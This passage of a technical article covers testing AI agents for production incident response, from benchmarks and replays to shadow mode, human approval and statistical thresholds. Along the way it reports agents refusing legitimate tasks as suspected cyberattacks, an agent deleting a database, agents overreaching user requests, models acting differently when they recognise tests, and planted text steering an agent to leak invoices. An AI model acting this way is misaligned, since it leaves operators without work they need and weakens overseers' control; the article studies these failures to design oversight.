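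Agents often repaired a failure after diagnosing it wrongly. The table implies that about 30% of the successful repairs by STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 in a quiet system followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent corrected itself when the failure persisted, and sometimes it matched a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. It made 3.82 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a right one. SREGym scores only the final state of the system, so failed attempts don't lower the agent's score. On the payment service, the extra attempts would have affected customers.

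An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still repair it badly. In SREGym, the agents failed to repair between 11% and 32% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. Fu and colleagues cite a worse result from R2Act, by Qi and colleagues (2026), where 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. They also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators made a safe repair in 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system in 17.9%. These results give the shop good reason to keep its database failover at the approval step.

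Incident-Arena has the strictest check of these benchmarks. After the agent finishes, traffic continues for three minutes while the benchmark measures speed, errors and completed requests. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and verifies that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. Triggering the fault again is more valuable than the extra traffic, because three minutes would be too short to expose the shop's faulty cache if the memory took hours to fill.

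Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time. There are only 20 tasks, designed to target known weaknesses of leading models, so an agent could do much better on routine incidents. Some models occasionally refused a task because their safeguards mistook it for a cyberattack. The researchers retried these cases up to three times before counting them as failures. An operator should test for such refusals too, since someone has to handle any incident the agent refuses, even at night.

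### Finding causes in recorded telemetry

A test that takes fewer resources is to give the agent recorded telemetry and ask only for the cause of the failure. The best-known benchmark of this kind, OpenRCA, has 335 failures and more than 68 GB of data. When it appeared in 2025, the best agent solved 11.34% of the cases. That score is out of date, but *DataTrace* (November 2026) still describes strong models as solving well under half. OpenRCA's own agent writes programs to search the raw data, a method that *EviRCA* (2026) found resource-intensive and unstable.

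OpenRCA is easier than real work in one respect. The agent receives lists of the possible components and reasons for failure, as *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes, while an engineer facing a new fault has no such lists.

An agent may also guess the correct answer. If 60% of the shop's past incidents started in the payment service, an agent that always named that service would be right 60% of the time. OpenRCA 2.0 records how each fault spread so that testers can check an agent's reasoning as well as its answer. In about a fifth of the cases where the tested agents named the right service, no verified causal path supported the answer, and the agents rarely found the complete set of causes. In the shop's incident, an agent might find the faulty release but miss the retry settings at checkout, and those settings would make the next slowdown just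 as bad.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined how such gaps arise in 5,000 investigations by agents. In successful investigations, the agent mostly stayed with the services the fault had affected and used the evidence it retrieved, while in failed ones it more often strayed from those services, or retrieved the decisive evidence and then ignored it. A prototype that guards against the common mistakes improved accuracy in all fourteen set-ups tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. An operator who reads an agent's failed investigations may therefore be able to correct some of its mistakes without waiting for a better model.

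An average score can hide large differences between kinds of fault. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), one agent found the cause of 93% of faults in application code but only 41% of faults where a resource such as memory or processing power ran out. The shop's most frequent incident, a payment server running out of memory, is of the second kind. The agent should therefore be scored separately for each class of action the shop might approve.

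ORCA-bench tests agents on 1,079 on-call tasks. One agent invented causes in 40% of cases, but Fu and colleagues point out that it ran on the weakest model tested. Giving the agents access to source code changed every measure, so a test should give an agent exactly the access it will have in production.

In 195 of the ORCA-bench tasks, nothing is wrong. Tasks like these are essential for testing an agent that acts unprompted, because they show whether it leaves a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, including their own, and only ORCA-bench fully covers cases in which the right response is to change nothing. But agents in ORCA-bench cannot change anything, so published scores give an operator little idea of how often an agent would restart a healthy server. The operator can measure this by sending the agent false alarms in a sandbox and counting the changes it requests.

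### Replaying past incidents

Operators can replay past incidents to learn how an agent would handle their own systems, which benchmarks don't cover. They give the agent the stored telemetry and compare its diagnosis with the cause that engineers eventually established.

Test results can be too good if the agent sees information recorded later in the incident or after it. Suppose engineers ended an incident by rolling back a release. An agent that finds the rollback in the release history can infer the cause from it. The incident ticket may name the cause, and so may a troubleshooting guide updated the following week. Every tool therefore has to return only what was available at the time, including old versions of guides and service maps. The cut-off should move forward as the investigation proceeds, because an engineer who has worked for ten minutes has ten more minutes of telemetry than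 she had when the alert fired.

A fixed record also does not change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent requests detailed logs that nobody turned on during the real incident, there are none to return. Replay also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had drained a site that the engineers left in service.

The choice of incidents also biases the test, because the records contain only problems that somebody noticed and wrote up. The shop has about 2,000 restarts a year, but its engineers may have established the cause of only 60. Those 60 were probably serious enough to deserve a review, so they provide little evidence about the routine cases that the shop most wants to hand over.

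In a press release of 19 November 2026, ResolveAI, which sells an agent for on-call work, describes SRE-1, a model trained on production alerts. During training, the company froze every tool at the moment the alert fired so that the model could not look up the answer. It then tested SRE-1 on 49 difficult production cases, five times each. Training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%, and the company claims that five SRE-1 investigations combined match the strongest general model it tested, at lower cost. In a separate test on 178 alerts, ResolveAI's complete product solved about twice as many incidents as general coding agents did.

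These are the vendor's own claims, based on cases it selected. The press release does not establish whether the 49 cases were new to the model, which matters because a model can improve on familiar incidents without getting better at unfamiliar ones. The release also includes customer reports of up to 95% accuracy. The gap between 38.8% and 95% shows how much a score depends on the choice of cases, so buyers should ask for a replay of their own incidents.

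### How Google builds and scores its tests

A replay also needs reliable answers to score against, and engineers have little time to write them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google sorts its evaluation data into three levels of quality. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels. Programs also produce the silver labels, but Google measures their reliability against expert judgements and requires a minimum quality. Human experts verify the gold labels.

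Google asks engineers for gold labels during their normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests the specific mitigations she applied, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Another program reconstructs the course of the incident from chat messages, notes and commands.

Google also sends a varied sample of incidents to experts, because bronze labels can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a mitigation in 200 incidents and matches the bronze label in 170, so its observed precision is 85%. Experts check 34 of the matches and find that in 4 of them the agent and the label are both wrong. They also check 10 of the 30 mismatches and find that the agent was right in 2. The estimated true precision is then

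(170 × 30/34 + 30 × 2/10) / 200 = (150 + 6) / 200 = 78%

The agent and the labelling rules made the same mistakes, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading log entry. An operator with only bronze labels would not have noticed these mistakes.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. Another language model grades the agent's reasoning and use of tools. The test of the proposed mitigation is stricter. Code compares it with the gold label and accepts only an exact match, so "roll back" fails unless the agent also names the right program and version.

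Google reports both precision and recall for these matches. If the shop's agent proposes a mitigation in 60 of 100 incidents and 54 are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. Precision matters more when the agent acts unattended, provided it hands the other 40 incidents to a person. But an agent can raise its precision by attempting only easy incidents, so an operator needs both numbers to judge it.

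### The right service and the wrong release

Suppose the shop's payment service moved from version 41 to version 42 on Tuesday and to version 43 on Wednesday. Version 42 introduced the faulty cache, while version 43 only reworded the receipts. Payments slow down on Wednesday evening. The gold answer is to roll the service back to version 41. The agent finds that version 43 is the latest release, concludes that this version has a memory fault, and proposes a rollback to version 42.

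| Scoring method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference text | High score | The two rollbacks differ by one digit |
| Name of the faulty service | Pass | Both answers name the payment service |
| Alert cleared after the change | Pass | Installing version 42 restarts the servers and empties their memory |
| SREGym's checklist for diagnoses | Probably fail | The agent blames the wrong release |
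| Google's exact match | Fail | The version is wrong |

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that similarity scores can hide partly wrong diagnoses in this way. If the agent had acted, payments would have recovered for a few hours and then slowed again overnight, after the agent had closed the incident.

The result from SREGym depends on partial credit. A language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about the location of the fault, its details and the extent of the failure. Each of these three parts gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the total is

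*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3

The threshold for a pass is 7/9, or about 0.78. If the agent gets the location and extent right but earns no credit for the details, *S* is 0.67 and it fails. But it passes if the grader gives it most of the marks for details because it recognised a memory fault, even though it got the release wrong.

Exact matching avoids this problem but can reject good answers. Turning off the cache through a setting might have fixed the payment service faster than a rollback, but it would count as wrong. Clark and colleagues use a checklist because they often saw benchmarks mark correct diagnoses as wrong for not matching a fixed label. Their objection applies mainly to explanations, since engineers can describe one cause in many ways, while a command must be written exactly before anyone can run it. The shop could grade the diagnosis with a checklist and the action by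 exact matching, accepting more than one action where several would work.

Gold labels can also be wrong, because they record what engineers did, which may not have been the best fix. If the shop's engineers have always restarted servers when memory filled up, the gold answer is a restart, and an agent that finds the faulty release and proposes a rollback will lose marks. Somebody has to correct such labels after each incident review. Labels may also be unreliable if an engineer accepted a suggested one at 4 a.m. without checking it carefully.

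### Why real incidents are harder

Injected faults are cleaner than natural ones. To generate each case, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) restores a clean copy of the application and confirms that it is healthy before injecting a fault, so the testers know the one thing that is wrong. Real faults may build up over weeks, overlap with one another or start at an outside supplier. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) concludes that oversimplified benchmarks may overstate how well diagnostic methods work. The benchmark it proposes instead keeps 1,430 validated failures out of 9,152 injections. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to ordinary operations, although its designers still chose the faults. It runs a live system continuously while faults overlap, including some that arrive through new releases.

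A model may also have seen a public benchmark, or something very like it, during training. It could then recognise an injected fault and give the right answer without diagnosing it. Fu and colleagues inject new faults and block access to websites that host code, so that the agent cannot look up answers. They also remove signs that the task is a test, because models can often tell. In a 2025 study they cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in production. Testing on the operator's own recent incidents is the best protection against memorised answers, provided the agent cannot find the incident reviews.

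**Model graders** add errors to the scores. Clark and colleagues had an expert label 100 diagnoses and compared the verdicts of three language models with the expert's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the published results, agreed with the expert on 95, Kimi K2.5 on 88 and GPT-5.4 on 85. Claude Code's lead of 2.6 percentage points over Codex in diagnosis is smaller than even Sonnet 4.6's error rate, so it does not show which agent is better. Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the agents it graded, so it may share some of their mistakes. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other on 97 diagnoses, more often than either agreed with the expert. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of grader, but the two models could also be making the same mistakes.

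**Missing telemetry** is common in production, where systems often keep only a sample of traces and lose some logs. An agent cannot recover data that was never recorded by reasoning about it, so it should request another measurement or hand the incident to a person and explain what is missing. Most benchmarks count that as a failure, which rewards guessing. Zhao and colleagues propose giving credit for a justified refusal to answer and penalising an unsupported attempt to change the system more than an unnecessary query.

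The shop can add this test to its replays by removing the one record that identifies an incident's cause, such as the entry for Tuesday's release. An agent that still names version 42 as the cause with the same confidence was not relying on that record. If it confidently names version 43 instead, it will probably also give confident diagnoses in production whenever the evidence is incomplete.

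## Running on live incidents: shadow mode and human approval

An agent that has done well on recorded incidents can move on to live ones, first in shadow mode, where it can change nothing, and then at the approval step, where an engineer decides whether its actions go ahead. Shadow mode tests the agent's judgement while evidence is still coming in. The approval step also shows how the agent's actions affect production, but the results then depend on the engineer's judgement as well as the agent's, so the shop has to test both.

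### Running in shadow mode

Suppose the agent is in shadow mode when payments slow down on Wednesday evening. As before, version 42 introduced the faulty cache and version 43 only reworded the receipts. The shop could proceed as follows:

1. The alert starts the agent and pages the on-call engineer at the same moment.
2. The agent investigates with read-only access and submits a proposal in the form the gateway would need, such as "roll back the payment service to version 41".
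3. Software outside the agent freezes the proposal by storing it with the time and blocking later edits.
4. The engineer deals with the incident without seeing the proposal.
5. Once the incident review has established the cause, somebody compares the frozen proposal with it.

A proposal counts only if it was locked before the engineer made her first change. Otherwise her repair could reveal the cause to the agent, as it can in a replay. If the agent is too slow, the shop records it as having made no proposal.

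Hiding the proposal from the engineer keeps her diagnosis independent and shows how well she does unaided. But customers may wait longer for a fix while a correct proposal is hidden from her. The shop could release the proposal if the incident is still open after 20 minutes, and accept that her decision in that case was not independent.

Step 5 uses the verified cause for comparison because the engineer's action, like a gold label, can be wrong. Scoring the agent by how often it agrees with the engineer would give it credit whenever both chose the same needless restart.

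The frozen record should contain the evidence as well as the answer. Zhao and colleagues want their investigation records to separate observed facts, each tied to a source and a time interval, from inferences with a stated uncertainty. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, adds the policies in effect, the model version, and the hypotheses the agent considered and rejected. This record shows whether a wrong proposal came from missing telemetry, an outdated guide or bad reasoning, each of which needs a different fix.

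Unlike benchmarks, shadow mode also lets the shop count how often the agent would have changed a healthy system in response to an alert that was false or cleared by itself.

### Why an untried proposal has no full score

If the agent and the engineer choose the same action, the result of the engineer's action is fair evidence about the agent's proposal, but if they choose differently, nobody learns what the agent's action would have done. Suppose the agent proposed draining site B and the engineer replaced a faulty network device there instead. The review can confirm that the agent found the right site and the right cause, but it can't establish whether draining the site would have led customers' retries to overload the other two sites.

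The shop can still put limits on the success rate. Suppose the agent proposes an action in 100 incidents. In 70 of them, the proposal matches what the engineer did, and 66 of those actions work. The other 30 proposals were never tried, so the success rate is between 66% and 96%. If the reviews show that 12 of the 30 rested on a wrong diagnosis, and the shop counts those as failures, the upper limit falls to 84%. Counting only the 70 matches would give a success rate of 94%, but these are probably the easier incidents, since two independent investigations reached the same answer.

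Shadow mode also tests only the agent's first proposal, because the engineer's action then changes the incident. The repeated repair attempts that followed wrong diagnoses on SREGym would never appear in a shadow record.

### What a read-only agent can do for engineers

As a step between shadow mode and approval, many teams show engineers the agent's diagnosis but leave every repair to them. Kiro, the Amazon coding tool from the December 2025 outage, diagnoses incidents in this way for the team that runs its servers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the ticket contained a diagnosis, the hypotheses the agent had ruled out, and a recommended next step. The engineer read the ticket, decided what to do,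 and typed a one-sentence instruction.

The team starts one agent session per ticket. The session gets an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits. It links each claim it posts to the query that produced it. The system sends ambiguous questions to models from three providers. If their answers differ, it gathers more evidence, which is safer than accepting the majority answer.

The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates. The on-call engineer steers the session and decides what happens next. The agent can draft a new playbook after an unfamiliar incident, but engineers review the draft. It can also file tickets with other teams, and a shared tracker prevents multiple agents investigating the same incident from filing duplicate tickets.

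According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, and the team can put controls on the rest. This is how a team can hand over so much triage while giving the agent little authority. The other 3.1% could still be dangerous, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single call.

The account comes from the team that built the agent, on the product's own website, and one good night can't establish an accuracy rate. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs, but engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice, so these figures don't give an error rate either. The system stores each correction and supplies it to every later session, so a bad correction would affect all of them. This mechanism has already failed once, when it accepted whatever text was pending.

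Corrections may also fail to carry over to similar cases. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Palcuie describes a fault that Claude keeps misreading. The servers cache intermediate results for each prompt. When they lose the cache, they have to process the prompts again, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude concludes that demand has grown and that the service needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions fixes this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others. He adds that new colleagues are immediately swayed by the wrong explanation.

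Palcuie nevertheless consults Claude before his dashboards, because it searches faster and more widely than he can. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. It found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images, that about 200 accounts were sending them, and that somebody had created some 4,000 similar accounts in the same period. It recommended treating the problem as fraud, whereas he would have reported a software bug.

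Each step in the fraud case was a count that Palcuie could check, but the cache graph fitted two explanations and Claude chose the more familiar one. The payment service can cause the same confusion. When checkout retries slow calls, payment requests double and look like extra demand, but the number of customers placing orders stays flat. An engineer who sees only the request count will probably agree to add servers.

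### How much time assistance saves

Google has the best public figures on how much diagnosis alone helps. In an A/B test, it found that giving responders a single credible lead on the cause, with suggested steps for checking it, reduced average time to mitigation by 10%. If the shop's incidents took 30 minutes to mitigate, a similar reduction would save three minutes.

The reduction of roughly 44% has a narrower scope. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the dashboards behind it rely on more than a hundred specialised troubleshooting programs that product teams have written. Incidents with such a program may well be better understood than others, and other improvements could account for some of the reduction. The two percentages can't be added together, and neither measures how often the suggested cause was right.

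Comparisons over time are even harder to interpret. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that mean time to repair at Krafton, a video game company, fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Junghun Kim, an engineer there, credits the company's response process, "not some sort of AI magic", though a vendor could easily credit the AI assistants Krafton also uses. He limits the AI to assistance because a wrong action that is hard to undo would be too risky.

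### What the approver needs to see

Once the agent can act, the approval request becomes a safety device that somebody has to design. The shop's engineer should see five things before she agrees to a change. For a database failover at 3 a.m., they might look like this:

| What she sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The main payment database, which checkout and the order queue also use |
| Exact command | The command and its parameters, as the gateway will run them |
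| Expected effect | Payments stop for about a minute; the standby is 40 seconds behind, so about 50 payments may lose their records |
| Evidence against the diagnosis | Site C reaches the database normally, so the fault may be in the network |
| Way back | Switching back takes ten minutes and does not restore lost records |

An agent is most likely to leave out the fourth row, since it has usually settled on a diagnosis by then. The gateway can fill in part of that row by running fixed checks, such as testing the database from every site.

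Many current approval prompts offer much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had switched approval off, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

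Someone who reviews the exact command can still miss the problem when the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look correct. Similarly, a drain of site B may look safe to an engineer who doesn't know that the agent removed servers from site C ten minutes earlier.

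Hossain and colleagues propose an interface that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the action as logged by a trusted recorder rather than as described by the agent, and the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Each statement links to the events that support it. If the action's parameters change after the review, the system checks them again.

### Sorting the results

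After the review has established the cause, every incident at the approval step falls into one of five groups.

| Result | Example from the shop | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and right | Rollback to version 41 | Count it as a success, for this action class only |
| Approved and wrong | Rollback to version 42, although the alert cleared | Examine both the agent and the request that the engineer saw |
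| Refused rightly | Drain of B when C was short of servers | Count it as an error by the agent that did no harm |
| Refused wrongly | Failover refused, and the database then crashed | Find out what evidence the engineer lacked |
| No proposal | The agent found no cause and called a person | Check whether it was right to stop |

If the engineer changes "42" to "41" and approves the rollback, the agent's original proposal should count as correctly refused. Otherwise, her correction would improve the agent's score. Requests that expire unanswered should be counted separately, because a rising number suggests that nobody has time to review them. Wrongly refused proposals, like those in shadow mode, are hard to assess because nobody carried them out.

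An agent that makes no proposal can still be useful if it explains what it has done. When Google's AI Operator cannot find a cause, it gives the engineer its whole investigation so that she doesn't have to start again.

A count of accepted work combines the first two rows and leaves out the rest. Snowflake, a data company, reports that people have merged hundreds of the repairs its agent proposed for broken data pipelines. This shows that engineers find the repairs useful. To know how often the agent was right, a buyer would also need to see the refused repairs and a later check of the merged ones.

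### Is approval a safeguard?

The argument for human approval is that a person who understands the service will stop a bad action before it does harm. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's bad actions.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

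| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped a good deal, but even with the best interface, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. After adjustment, the linked version did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

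In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group wrote standing rules that allowed a kind of action, forbade it or required the agent to ask.

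People who were asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Those who wrote rules let through about 60%, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved what the agent asked to do. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

In both experiments, human approval stopped many bad actions that an unsupervised agent would have carried out, but it let through far too many to be the only protection against irreversible actions. Neither experiment involved on-call engineers, who may catch more errors because they know their systems better than the participants knew the invented tasks. But wrong proposals would be much rarer on a payment service than in either study, and an engineer who has seen fifty good proposals may not expect the next to be bad.

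### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People who rely on an automated aid can make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). The tendency behind both is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. Refusing an agent's proposal at 3 a.m. takes a lot of effort, because the engineer then has to find the fault herself.

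The bias may be weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. When other studies also matched experts to tasks this way but still found a bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers with no stake in the answer. An engineer has a stake in whether payments work, so the failure rates in the two approval experiments may be higher than hers would be. Palcuie's remark about his new colleagues suggests that experience with the particular system matters too.

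Reviewers who see too many requests can start approving them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately. Someone who could trigger false alerts in the shop might hide one harmful proposal among dozens of harmless ones.

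*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that sends every request to a person can be less safe than one that sends only some, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. For the shop, this is a reason to stop sending routine restarts to the engineer, so that she has more attention left when she has to judge a failover.

Yan's results give reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of requests. People with standing rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18.0, and they approved more of the overreach. The groups also differed in other ways, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. But an engineer who gets fewer requests still needs a reason to doubt them and the evidence to act on that doubt.

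### Measuring the reviewer

The shop can test how carefully its engineers review proposals by **seeding wrong proposals** among the real ones. It can use the agent's own mistakes from shadow mode, which are more realistic than invented ones. The gateway marks each seeded proposal as a test, never carries it out, and tells the engineer it was a test as soon as she has decided. Engineers should know about the tests beforehand, and the shop should not send any during a serious incident. It also needs to seed correct proposals from old incidents, because otherwise an engineer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

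**Time spent** is a cruder measure. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the plain log took longer and approved more unsafe requests than those with the linked version, so a slow decision is not necessarily careful. A very fast decision is more informative, because nobody can read the evidence for a database failover in three seconds.

The interface can also record the **evidence opened**, meaning which linked graphs and logs the engineer looked at. If she approves twenty proposals in a row without opening anything, she is relying entirely on the agent's summary. However, opening a graph doesn't prove that she understood it.

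A more direct test of automation bias is to have the engineer write down her own diagnosis before seeing the agent's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, describes counting how often wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. Deciding first also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It takes several minutes per incident, so the shop might require it only for failovers and a small sample of restarts.

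These measurements change how the shop should read its approval record. Suppose the agent proposes 160 restarts in four weeks. Engineers approve 154, none of which leads to a complaint, and rightly refuse the other 6. The agent appears to have been right in 154 of 160 cases, or 96%.

Now suppose the shop also seeded 20 wrong proposals and the engineers caught 12. If they catch real errors at the same rate of 60%, the 6 refusals imply

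6 / 0.6 = 10

wrong proposals in total. Four of these are among the approvals, so the agent was right in about 150 cases, or 94%. Nobody noticed the four because an unnecessary restart does little visible harm.

With only 20 seeded errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. That range alone would put the agent's accuracy between about 90% and 95%. The estimate also assumes that the seeded errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were easier, the engineers missed more than four real errors.

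The shop can use the same numbers to make a first estimate of what would happen if it stopped asking for approval. Wrong restarts would increase from 4 to 10 per four weeks, because nobody would catch the other 6. The shop might accept that for single-server restarts if it had enough cases to trust the estimate.

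## How much evidence justifies removing human approval

During the four weeks in which the shop required approval for restarts, about 10 of the agent's 160 proposals were wrong. The shop has to decide whether that error rate would be acceptable without human approval, and whether 160 cases are enough to estimate it reliably. It should set the standard before it looks at the record, because a team that has spent months on an agent will tend to find almost any record good enough.

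The standard has to define a false action, set the highest rate the shop will tolerate, and specify how confident the shop wants to be that the true rate is lower. A restart counts as false if it was unnecessary, hit the wrong server, or was used instead of a better remedy such as a rollback. A tolerance of 5% allows eight false restarts in four weeks, most of which would interrupt about one payment each. If the shop requires 95% confidence, an agent whose true rate is at or above that limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

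Published rules are rarely this explicit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's agents act unattended only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against expert-verified answers, but give no rate or sample size. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes letting software-release agents act alone within narrow bounds after 90% agreement with their approvers over 50 actions, and giving them almost full autonomy after 95% success over 100 deployments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces a similar threshold, 95% of proposals approved without changes, to a single practitioner's article and notes that nobody had measured whether it works.

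These thresholds could allow higher error rates than they appear to. An agent with 5 errors in 50 actions could have a true error rate of 20%, and one with 5 errors in 100 could have a true rate of 10%.

### What a clean record proves

Assume for now that every restart has the same chance *p* of being a false action, and that the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases without a false action is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set

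(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

After *n* clean cases, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*.

| To show a rate below | Clean cases needed | Weeks at 40 cases a week | Engineers' time at 5 minutes per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | 250 hours |

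For the database failover, which happens twice a year, 59 cases would take almost 30 years.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies this formula to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases cannot rule out a false-action rate of 25.9%, so they are too few to tell a good agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. The chance that the next action fails is a different figure, which would be 1 in 12, or about 8%, if every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand.

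A record with errors can still pass if it is longer. To show a rate below 5%, the shop needs 93 cases if one of them was false and 124 if two were. Its actual record of about 10 errors in 160 cases is consistent with a true rate of about 10%, so the agent fails.

### Cases that share a cause

The shop's restarts are not independent. A release that leaks memory may fill up four servers in one evening, and an agent that misreads the first will probably misread the others in the same way. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

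*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, *D* is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Showing a rate below 1% then takes about 748 clean cases instead of 299, or 19 weeks instead of 7.5.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven collections of agent runs that include several attempts at the same task. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of them. One collection had 520 runs on only 13 tasks. Its design effect was 17.6, so the runs carried about as much information as 30 independent ones.

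The researchers also tested a method that ignores the grouping. On one collection, with an error limit of 20%, it allowed automatic judging for 98% of the runs. When they redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, well above the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

Gan and colleagues prefer to redraw whole groups many times, recalculate the error rate each time, and accept a rule only if nearly all the results stay below the limit. This works only when the record contains some errors, because redrawing from a clean record always gives a rate of zero. A clean record also doesn't show how strongly errors are correlated within a group, so the cautious choice is to count each group as one case. 299 clean restarts in groups of four then count as 75 cases, and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 4%.

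### Checking the record every week

The formula assumes that the shop fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the record once. A team that checks every Monday and promotes the agent as soon as the record passes gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated this with a fair coin. A test for bias with a nominal error rate of 5%, applied at five points over 200 tosses, gave a false positive in 16.5% of runs. A test designed for repeated checking did so in 3.1%.

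Taneja and Weber's own product has an extreme version of the problem. It resets the count to zero after every rejected action and promotes the agent when the count reaches its target. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to achieve 59 clean ones in a row, and present this as the rule's drawback. More seriously, such an agent is always promoted eventually, which would take about ten weeks in the shop. Even an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would be promoted, after about 5,000 cases on average.

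A sequential test allows the shop to look as often as it likes. The version below follows one that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares a good agent, with a false-action rate of 1%, with a barely unacceptable one at 5%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean case, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, because a clean case is slightly more likely from the good agent.
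3. After each false action, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Promote the agent if the score reaches 20. Stop the trial and fix the agent if the score falls below 0.05.

The threshold of 20 produces the 95% confidence. For an agent with a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

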